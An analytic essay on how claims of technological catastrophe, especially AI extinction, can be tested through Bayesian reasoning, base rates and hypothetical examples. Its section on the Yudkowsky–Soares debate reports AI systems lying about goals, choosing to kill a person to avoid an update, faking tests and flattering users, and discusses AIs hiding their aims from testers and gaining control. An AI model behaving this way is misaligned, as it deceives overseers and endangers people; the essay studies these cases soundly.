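# How claims about future technological catastrophe can be tested by hypothetical examples and by the past

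## What would count as a test of a claim about future catastrophe?

People have claimed that several technologies, including nuclear weapons, particle accelerators and artificial intelligence (AI), could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or permanently disempowers a large share of humanity. The worst kind is an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. No technology has yet caused a catastrophe in this sense, so people who argue over such claims have no instance to examine. They argue instead from imagined cases, the frequency of past disasters, similarities to older technologies, small accidents and the record of earlier alarms. How useful that material is depends on exactly what is being claimed and what it would mean to test it.

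### Four versions of one claim

Someone who says "AI could cause human extinction" may be making a possibility claim, that at least one course of events consistent with physics and with what the world contains leads from AI to extinction. Or they may be making a conditional claim, that AI would cause extinction if people built it in a certain way. A probability claim adds a number and a date, such as 5% by 2100. A mechanism claim specifies the route, such as an engineered pandemic. A person can consistently hold one of these claims and reject another, for example by accepting that extinction is possible but putting its probability at one in a million.

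All four appear in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy. His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. The team expected some people to survive even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, and the main obstacle would then be communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone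 either, but a few hundred million tons of much more potent greenhouse gases would. Vermeer concluded that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but possible.

One sound scenario is enough to establish that a catastrophe is possible, but refuting that claim requires ruling out every route, including those nobody has thought of. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes this point by arguing that once humans have lost control to an AI, it can kill a population with simple means, as historical genocides show, and has no need to hurry. So if the exercise had found no route among its three candidates, that would have been weak evidence of impossibility. Finding a route, however, shows very little about how likely the catastrophe is.

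Conditional claims are easier to investigate, because an experimenter can often test their parts. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without humans. An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. A stronger and more alarming claim is that an AI with a given set of powers *would* cause extinction. Evidence that today's systems lack one of the powers refutes neither claim, but it does affect how likely it is that an AI will soon have them all.

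The observations relevant to a mechanism claim concern single links in a chain. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out such a chain: a hazardous process involving AI has real-world effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, recovery fails, and the outcome becomes permanent. They insist that each link needs its own argument. A demonstration that an AI system can help design a pathogen would support an early link, but it would not show whether isolated communities survive. Evidence that one essential link fails would rule out that route to catastrophe, but not other routes.

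The remaining claim, about probability, is the one policymakers most want and the hardest to check. Forecasters often give a figure between 0 and 10% for extinction from AI by 2100, and Vermeer doubts that such figures are much use for policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), go further and call estimating the probability "not meaningful". Even if such estimates are meaningful, they are hard to test. Suppose one forecaster says 10%, another says 1%, and humanity survives to 2100. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so it doesn't prove either wrong and gives almost no reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

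### What makes an observation a test

An observation tests a claim to the extent that it was more probable on one answer than on the other. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probability that someone gives to the claim before taking the observation into account is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, connects them. It is simplest in odds, the chance for a claim set against the chance against it:

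posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. We then observe something that had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the posterior odds are 1.5 to 19 and the posterior probability is 1.5 / 20.5, or about 7.3%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true and 950 are false. The observation occurs for 45 of the true claims and 570 of the false ones, so 45 of the 615 claims with the observation are true.

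Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being true, and we look for something we would observe with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. Observing it raises the probability of the claim from 5% to about 7.3%, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Looking and not finding it gives a ratio of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and lowers the probability to about 1.3%, so in this example the absence is the more informative result. If the observation had a probability of 0.9 either way, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 5%, however vivid the observation. Raising the probability from 5% to 50% takes a ratio of 19, which would require at least eight independent observations as strong as the one in this example.

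Disputes over evidence are often about the second of the two probabilities, that of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. Vermeer notes that developers have observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. Two readers who accept this observation may still disagree about the ratio. One may think that any capable system would show such behaviour under test, dangerous or not, and so put the ratio near 1. The other may think that a harmless system would rarely show it, and so put the ratio much higher.

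The prior matters too, and more than usual. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, observe that a poor prior does little harm in most of science because further evidence keeps correcting it. Where evidence is sparse, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. The observation from the example moves a person who starts at 0.1% to 0.15%, and a person who starts at 50% to 60%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree as much as before.

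Probability in this sense is a degree of belief. Frequentists instead define probability by how often an outcome has occurred in repeated observations, and human extinction has no such frequency, as Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. A test by likelihood ratio is also a matter of degree, so it is more modest than a test of a falsifiable hypothesis. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument by the investor Marc Andreessen that claims of AI catastrophe lack such a hypothesis.

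### Why nobody can run the direct test

The best test would be to observe whether the catastrophe happens under fair conditions. Engineers can do this repeatedly for ordinary hazards, for example by crashing many cars and counting the outcomes. But the astronomer Carl Sagan remarked in 1983 that theories about the end of the world cannot be verified by experiment, "or at least, not more than once" (quoted by Rowe and Beard).

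Waiting for the event would eventually give an answer, but too late to be useful. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment for policymakers, calls this an "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes both sides of it: measures that governments take early, on thin evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible. Waiting is sometimes reasonable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence, defers work on some risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them, because it expects that researchers will still see those risks coming, but it rules out this approach for severe harms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that insisting on too much evidence before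 acting can make the evidence harder to gather.

Even a patient observer would have a distorted record, because nobody survives to record an event that kills everyone, however probable it was. This is called an observation selection effect. Successful warnings also distort the record. Rowe and Beard note that people who take a risk more seriously work harder to prevent it. If no catastrophe follows, that outcome fits a false alarm about as well as a real danger that people averted.

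These obstacles are severe only for the most extreme catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on AI risks as uneven, and counts harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities among those with robust empirical support. Such harms happen often, and people survive to report them.

### Trans-science

This problem is older than the debate about AI. In *Science and trans-science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts estimate it by drawing a tree of possible component failures and combining the known failure rates of the parts. Weinberg thought the results were suspect because the probability is so small, perhaps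 10⁻⁷ per reactor per year, and because nobody can prove that the tree includes every possible failure. A direct check would require building, say, 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

That is 10 million reactor-years. According to the reactor database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world had accumulated 20,551 reactor-years of experience as of January 2026, about a five-hundredth of that amount. Even the full experiment would be a poor test, because if the true rate were exactly 10⁻⁷, the 10 million reactor-years would pass without an accident about 37% of the time.

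Weinberg wanted scientists to answer whatever parts of such questions they could and to say plainly which parts they could not. His example was the safety rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. If all the rods in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the operators had further countermeasures. That conditional claim is ordinary science, and in his account nobody disputes it. Whether all the rods could ever fail together is trans-scientific, and qualified experts disagreed about it. The conditional claim about AI differs from the probability claim in the same way.

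A letter to *Minerva*, which had published Weinberg's essay *Science and Trans-Science*, objected under the same title that he had not distinguished questions that science can never answer from questions that it cannot answer yet. The risk of reactor accidents turned out to be partly a question of the second kind. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* revisited the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which Norman Rasmussen had put the chance of a core melt in a light-water reactor at about 1 in 20,000 per year. The core at Three Mile Island melted after only 700 reactor-years, but another 1,500 then passed without a melt. If the true rate had been as high as 1 in 1,000, as one critic had suggested, the chance of such a long period without a melt would have been only 22%. On Rasmussen's figure it was about 93%, so the melt-free period favours his figure over the critic's by a likelihood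 ratio of roughly 4.

However, the result depends on where the count starts. If it includes the 700 years and the accident that ended them, the same arithmetic favours the critic by about 2.5 to 1. Weinberg treated Three Mile Island separately because its reactor differed from the ones Rasmussen had studied. A core melt is also small compared with human extinction. The worst accident in Rasmussen's study had an estimated 3,300 early deaths. Operating experience can correct an estimate only when the failures are survivable and the technology keeps running.

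### The substitutes

When people have no experience of an event, they turn to experience of something else, or to imagination. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, per case or per year. A letter in the journal Inference gives a base rate for reactors of one core-damage accident per 3,219 reactor-years up to the end of 2014, counting the meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and the choice of cases here is open to argument because Chernobyl's reactor differed in design from light-water reactors.

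A scenario is a hypothetical example extended into a sequence of events that leads to an outcome. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends scenario analysis for risks that have not yet occurred, together with probabilistic assessment of the kind Rasmussen carried out. It notes that neither is widely used for AI yet. A historical analogy is an inference from one or a few past cases to a new case that shares some of their causes, such as reasoning from the nuclear arms race to competition between AI developers.

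## Are claims of future catastrophe unfalsifiable?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Critics of warnings about AI often dismiss them as unfalsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make this charge forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was warning of extinction by AI years before today's AI companies existed.

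### What the book claims and what its critics find missing

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training leaves an AI with a tangle of drives that happen to produce the rewarded behaviour, rather than with the goals its developers intend. Evolution similarly left humans with a taste for ice cream. While the AI is weak, those drives mostly lead to helpful behaviour. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, would have the power to satisfy its drives in other ways, and would kill everyone as a side effect. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to do this, but the methods have to work on the first AI that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, however people trained it.

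Barnett and colleagues ask for evidence for the theory behind the prediction. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence. But a theory about what training does to AIs should also make predictions about existing AIs. If it only makes predictions about superintelligence, nobody can test it until it is too late for the result to be useful.

Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses parables in place of evidence. The chapter containing the main argument spends roughly 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 on an invented company and its AI, Mink, but presents almost no experimental research. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. When Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that AI might improve slowly, they compare AIs to captive dragons, which would roast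 their captors once mature, however slowly they had grown. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has ever observed a dragon, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make one safer. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, similarly criticizes the book for its "daisy chain of thought experiments".

*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, by a commentator who signs as S.K., answers the essay paragraph by paragraph. It calls the metaphors an unfortunate quirk of Yudkowsky's and restates the argument chapter by chapter without them. This is a fair defence of the argument's clarity, because a reader can examine the claims about training that remain without Mink. But the restatement does not by itself supply the observations that the critics asked for. The dragon story is a worse case, because it assumes that people could not correct an AI's drives while it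 was still weak, which was the question at issue.

### Six observations and two readings

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer observations, mostly in the book's online supplement. One of its pages, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists six:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
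- In an invented scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person, or acted out choosing it, rather than undergo an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests.
- Grok, a model made by xAI, wrote antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering towards its users after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

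The case for looking at such episodes is that an AI that wants to help and an AI with strange drives that usually coincide with helping would behave alike in ordinary conversation, and only unusual conditions would reveal the difference. According to the supplement, the six cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts and quite unlike what one would expect if making AIs nice were easy.

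Barnett and colleagues accept the cases but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the list fits "human drives" better than alien ones, because Hitler was human and they regard everything else on the list as human behaviour too. They add that the behaviour is rare. S.K. replies that some AI behaviour has no obvious human counterpart, such as one ChatGPT model's preoccupation with spirals. S.K. also says that even if the drives were human, that would be little comfort, because humans have committed genocide.

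The two sides disagree partly because they are comparing different pairs of hypotheses. Suppose a list like this had a probability of 0.9 if AIs have alien drives, 0.8 if they have human-like drives, and 0.2 if developers can easily make them reliably nice. The likelihood ratio would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 4.5 to 1, but alien over human-like drives by only about 1.1 to 1. So Yudkowsky and Soares can be right that the cases count against easy niceness, and their critics can also be right that the cases are hardly evidence of anything alien, though neither comparison establishes what a superintelligence would do.

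Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use AIs every day, in situations absent from the training data and often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. (They wrote before the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems.) The supplement responds that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this of anyone. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

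The supplement is right that what an AI says about itself is weak evidence of its drives. Training makes friendly talk nearly certain whatever those drives are, so the talk has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The supplement's argument is weaker for what AIs do across millions of varied tasks, where strange drives should show occasionally. We give the theory that the cookies are poisoned a tiny prior largely because we know a lot about colleagues, very few of whom have ever poisoned an office. The two sides disagree partly about whether the corresponding theory about AI deserves a tiny prior too.

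If seeing something would raise our confidence in a theory, failing to see it must lower our confidence, because the possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, always average out to the prior. In the previous section's worked example, the observation had a 61.5% chance of occurring, and the weighted average of the two posteriors was the prior of 5%. So nobody can count bad behaviour in favour of a theory and treat good behaviour under the same conditions as irrelevant. By citing the six cases, Yudkowsky and Soares commit themselves to saying that consistently good behaviour in strange conditions would have counted against their theory.

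The supplement page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* considers a finding that seems to favour the optimists. It answers that an LLM switches between personas, so the critical question is what drives lie behind the machinery that chooses the persona. That may be true, but unless the page specifies what a reassuring result about the machinery would look like, it can give this answer to almost any finding about behaviour.

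The critics are themselves inconsistent. They say that the theory makes no testable predictions about present systems, but also that it "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people do not observe. If it does predict this, the theory is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. Their more careful complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models, or how easily developers would get them to act friendly, and later maintained that their theories had been compatible with both. This complaint is about how people have used the theory, and its defenders could answer it by stating predictions in advance.

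### Does the charge apply to both sides?

A common defence of these claims is that if no observation before the event can distinguish "AI will kill everyone" from "AI will not kill everyone", the optimist's claim is as untestable as the pessimist's. This is correct in terms of likelihood ratios, since an observation that is equally likely under both claims favours neither.

A claim can therefore also be testable against one rival view but not another. Suppose someone says that a house fire will spread and kill the occupant. If a second person says the fire will go out, we can test the two claims by watching whether it spreads. If the second person instead agrees that the fire will spread but expects the occupant to escape, their predictions differ only at the very end. People who warned about AI early made a prediction that could be tested against the view that human-level AI would not arrive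 in their lifetimes. Progress in AI since then supports them on that point, but it does not favor them over an optimist who also expected powerful AI.

The symmetry is not complete, however, because a single catastrophe would refute the claim that none will ever happen, but no finite wait can refute the claim that one will happen some day. Waiting still provides some evidence. If one person puts the risk at 2% a year and another at zero, ten years without a catastrophe favour the second by 1.2 to 1, and fifty years by 2.7 to 1. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to come only with superintelligence. Years without a catastrophe before then are equally probable on their view and on the view that there is no risk, so they are not evidence for either.

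A theory compatible with every outcome is never refuted, but it also loses support relative to a more specific rival each time that rival predicts correctly. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A vague theory gives each of them 10%, while a sharper rival gives one of them 80% and divides the other 20% equally among the remaining nine. If the favoured outcome occurs, the evidence supports the sharper theory by 8 to 1. If any other outcome occurs, it supports the vague theory by 4.5 to 1. This disadvantage of vague theories is the part of the critics' charge that still holds after the appeal to symmetry.

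Another defence is that an untestable claim may still be true. This is correct, because the negation of a claim that is untestable in this sense is also untestable, and one of the two must be true. The reason to be suspicious is great confidence in a claim that nobody can check. A review in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI (give it the goals that people want), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Uncertainty about these questions is an equally good reason to doubt that either extinction or safety is nearly certain.

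S.K. argues that near-certainty is unnecessary, because building a superintelligence would be a bad idea even if it had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of bringing about a utopia. That may be a good argument for caution, but it supports a much weaker claim than the one in the book's title.

### Predicting the endpoint without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for early predictions more directly by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their example of a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers the buyer will pick or which will come up, but the ticket will almost certainly lose. *Book Review* quotes a passage from the book about another relatively easy kind of prediction, which begins with recognising that the laws of physics seem to allow something.

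An outcome can sometimes be predicted even when the steps leading to it or its exact timing cannot. A person who plays a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can be sure that it will win. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

In these cases, though, the confidence comes from public lottery odds, measured half-lives, and chess programs' enormous record of wins. There is no comparable record for superintelligence. The chess comparison also assumes several disputed things, such as that humans and AIs would be opponents in a single game and that an AI victory would mean killing everyone.

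The appeal to physics is sounder, but it supports only the claim that superintelligence is possible, not any estimate of how likely a superintelligence would be to kill everyone. Birds showed people that flight was possible centuries before anyone built an aeroplane. Human brains likewise show that intelligence is possible, and it seems arbitrary to assume that ours is the highest level.

Someone who can predict an outcome can usually also predict some of what will happen before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before the impact. Climate scientists who forecast the year 2100 also forecast 2040 and 2070, though they can't forecast the weather two months from now. A physicist who can't predict when a single atom with a one-minute half-life will decay can still predict that about half of a large sample will decay within a minute.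 So it would be unfair to demand that Yudkowsky and Soares predict dates or the names of companies, but a model good enough to justify high confidence in extinction should imply at least one thing about earlier AIs that a less alarming model does not.

Sometimes a theory explains why there would be no early signs. The theory that an AI would hide its aims until it was strong enough to win, for example, predicts that it would behave well until then. S.K. adds that no current model could survive without humans or take over, so none would gain anything by trying, and that the most advanced models can probably tell when someone is testing them. This is a coherent reason to expect the decisive evidence to come late. But it also makes the good behaviour of weak AIs about equally probable whether or not the pessimists are right, so they need some other basis for their confidence. Researchers can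 already check one part of the argument, the claim that models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp line between an AI too weak to be dangerous and one too strong to stop. They say Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice problems and correct them. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it.

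Gradual progress would weaken but not refute the argument that humanity gets only one try, because an AI that could hide its aims might keep hiding them throughout the middle range of ability. But if many AIs of varying ability passed through that range with hostile aims, some would probably misjudge their chances, act too soon and fail. Such failures would be evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and a long period without any would be evidence against it.

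### Models that fit all the evidence so far

According to a more formal argument from 2026, the available evidence cannot determine the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe at all, because of an obstacle called "evidential screening". For example, in one model of the future, AIs deceive their developers and eventually kill everyone, while in another, institutions adapt and keep AI under control. Both models have to fit the history of AI up to now, or nobody would hold them. If both make that history equally probable, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the history does not change the odds a person gives them.

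Suppose the grim model puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and the mild model puts it at 1%. Someone who gives the grim model a weight of 95% gets 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 86%. Someone who gives it a weight of 5% gets about 5%. Another year that goes as both models predicted changes neither figure. Any mixture of the two models gives a figure between 1% and 90%, but the evidence doesn't single out a point within that range.

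New evidence can even increase disagreement. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person may see this as a step towards an AI that nobody can contain, and another as a better way to secure software. Both become more confident in the view they already held.

People generally give simpler theories a higher prior, but they can still disagree about the starting weights. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that expresses a theory, which depends on the programming language. The grim model would be short in a language with a basic command for "misaligned optimiser", and the mild model would be short in one designed around institutions. The disagreement is limited because a program can translate one language into the other. If translators for the two directions take 10 bits in total, the two sets of starting odds can differ by a factor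 of at most 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Languages built on very different concepts would need much longer translators, so the limit would be much looser.

The argument also concerns how the event is defined. Humanity permanently loses its prospects if, after some point, it never recovers. No finite stretch of history can confirm such a loss, because humanity might still recover, or rule one out, because the loss might still come. This difficulty affects only claims about permanence, and a forecaster can avoid it by predicting something with a threshold and a date, such as the death of a given share of humanity by 2100.

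One objection to the screening argument is based on an imaginary planet the size of the Earth that no meteor has ever hit. Its intelligent inhabitants see through their telescopes a body the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They have no precedent, but they know physics and geology, so it would be absurd for them to call the probability of their extinction unknowable. According to the objection, the everyday world likewise contains more than enough information about algorithms, economics and politics for a sufficiently careful reasoner to settle the question about AI.

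According to the reply, the planet example is valid, but AI is not similar. The inhabitants agree about the mechanism, and they all accept how each new telescope reading changes the estimated chance of an impact. People who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. More facts do not help them if both models predicted those facts, and unlimited reasoning power would not help either, because reasoning cannot create the missing evidence.

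This explains why forecasts about AI can differ so widely among people who know the same facts. But the argument depends on the premise that the rival models fit the record equally well, which is a factual claim about particular models. The planet example shows that this premise can be false even when there is no precedent. Neither side in the dispute over the book accepts it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of current AIs supports their theory, while Barnett and colleagues say that it supports the opposite one. If either side is right, the ratio is not 1. Researchers can also study parts of the models in existing systems, such as how training shapes drives and how quickly abilities grow.

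*Why They Disagree* used LLMs to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, the LLMs classed 82% as having incompatible conclusions. The opposing sides differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and rarely over current facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast AI will gain new capabilities and whether people could recover from its failures. Guests on one podcast may not represent the wider debate, but this is roughly the pattern one would expect from the screening argument. It also suggests that evidence about speed and recovery would be more useful than further evidence about what AI can do today.

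### Observations that would separate the rivals

The screening argument's proposed remedy is for the rivals to agree in advance on a precursor (a smaller event that completes some of the steps towards the catastrophe) and on what it would mean if it occurred. One suggested precursor is an AI acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. If both sides consider such an event equally likely, its occurrence gives no reason to prefer either view, even if they agree that a catastrophe would require it.

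Some existing forecasts could serve this purpose. Ren gives a 60% probability that by the end of November 2026 AIs will meaningfully outperform most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Ren presents this as a challenge to a contrary prediction by AI Snake Oil, the project of Narayanan and Kapoor, and specifies what would count, such as beating expert human forecasters who have no help from AI. If a sceptic put the probability at 10%, the forecast coming true would favour Ren's view by 6 to 1, and its failure would favour the sceptic's by 2.25 to 1. But this tests only how fast AI is improving and gives no information about what drives an AI has.

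Fixing known faults is a poor test of the book's thesis about drives. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying there is a decent chance that companies will get AI-induced psychosis under control, with patches that push the weirdness further from view. Barnett and colleagues also expect patches to work, so success would surprise neither side. A more informative test would be how new models behave in conditions that developers have not yet patched, with unfamiliar tasks and more independence. If training produces strange drives that only happen to coincide with helpfulness, new kinds of failure should keep appearing in those conditions. Failures should become rarer there if developers' corrections teach a model something general.

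Suppose the pessimists thought there was a 70% chance that such failures would remain as frequent over the next three generations of models, and the optimists thought there was a 20% chance. Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely would then give the pessimists' view a probability of 78% if the failures persisted and 27% if they declined. Either result would be real progress in understanding what training does to an AI, but the claim that an AI with strange drives could kill everyone would need separate evidence.

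## What can a hypothetical example show?

The dragons and the invented company in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are hypothetical examples, imagined cases used to support or rebut a general claim. One such case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. If an engineer says that no single fault can stop both of a plant's cooling pumps, a colleague can prove her wrong by pointing out that both pumps draw their power from the same cable, even if that cable has never failed. But she can't tell from this whether to expect the accident once in a hundred years or once in a million.

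The cable also exposes a gap in her safety argument. Suppose each pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and she multiplied the two figures to get a 1 in a million chance of losing both. That calculation assumes the pumps fail independently. Her figure is about right if the cable hardly ever fails, but the true risk is about a hundred times higher if the cable fails once in 10,000 years. Somebody has to study the cable to find out how often it fails.

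An example can refute a claim only if the claim covers it. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, calls this the scope criterion and notes that studying butterflies cannot refute a theory of how birds fly. Disputes about imagined catastrophes often depend on whether the claim covers the imagined case.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

The best-known example of this kind comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He calls this "easy nukes" and asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear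 chain reaction in 1933, had discovered it.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. A ban on glass and batteries would have left glass scattered everywhere and batteries hidden in people's homes. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors live under strict surveillance, without glass or electricity.

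Bostrom generalises from this story to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade, so the term covers events well short of extinction.

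The easy nukes example refutes the claim that society could cope with anything it might discover. Civilization has survived all its inventions so far, but the example shows that this record depended partly on a fact about uranium that no institution controlled. Anyone who infers the claim from this record must therefore also assume that mass destruction will always require scarce materials or large organizations.

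A more careful optimist might claim only that society can cope with every technology that the laws of nature allow. The easy nukes example doesn't refute this claim, because we now know that nobody can make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A critic would have to describe a technology that could exist. Bostrom suggests a disease agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions from a single release, but only biologists can find out whether such an agent is possible. He says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

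To get from the story to a probability, we would first need a premise about how likely people are to use the bomb. Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of individuals would each destroy at least one city, because any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to. The expected number of attacks depends heavily on that chance, even if the physics stays the same. If 10 million people could build the bomb and one in 100,000 of them would use it, we should expect about 100 attacks. If only one in 100 million would use it, we should expect 0.1 attacks, which means roughly a 10% chance of any attack. Even 100 attacks might not meet his threshold directly. If each killed a million people, the total would be 100 million, whereas 15% of the present world population is about 1.2 billion. The rest of the damage would have to come from famine, civil war or economic collapse.

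We would also need to know how likely researchers are to find such a technology. Suppose there is a 2% chance that they find one by 2100, and an 80% chance that devastation follows if they do. The chance of devastation by this route is then 1.6%. If the chance of finding the technology is instead 1 in 10,000, the result is 0.008%. Thinking through easy nukes may help someone estimate the 80%, but it is almost no help with the 2%. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball stands for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A writer could describe a black ball whether or not the urn contains one, so the description is almost no evidence that it does (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

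The story can still give a particular person good reason to change their mind. Someone who put the risk at one in a million because institutions always cope has lost the grounds for that figure. They would need another reason to hold it, such as evidence that the relevant technologies are extremely hard to build.

### From conceivable to really possible

People can clearly imagine things that could never occur. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning consistent with the laws of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning that humans can build it. Easy nukes is not even physically possible. Often, though, nobody knows enough to say whether an imagined catastrophe is possible in either sense.

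The philosopher Gregor Betz tries to describe this ignorance more precisely in *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010). He argues that forecasters who cannot give reliable probabilities should at least distinguish between types of possibility. Scientists have shown that some hypotheses are consistent with what we know. Other hypotheses have been proposed but not yet excluded, because nobody has shown whether they fit our knowledge or conflict with it. A third group has been shown to conflict with it. The easy nukes hypothesis was in the second group before physicists understood nuclear fission, and it is now in the third. A catastrophe can remain unexcluded for a long time because few people have looked into it.

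Betz sets a demanding standard for showing that something is possible, because the hypothesis must be logically consistent with everything we know. One way to meet this standard is to argue for the hypothesis from things we know to be true. Climate models can't support such an argument, because they contain simplifications their makers know to be false. So a simulation that produces an extreme rise in sea level does not by itself establish that such a rise is possible.

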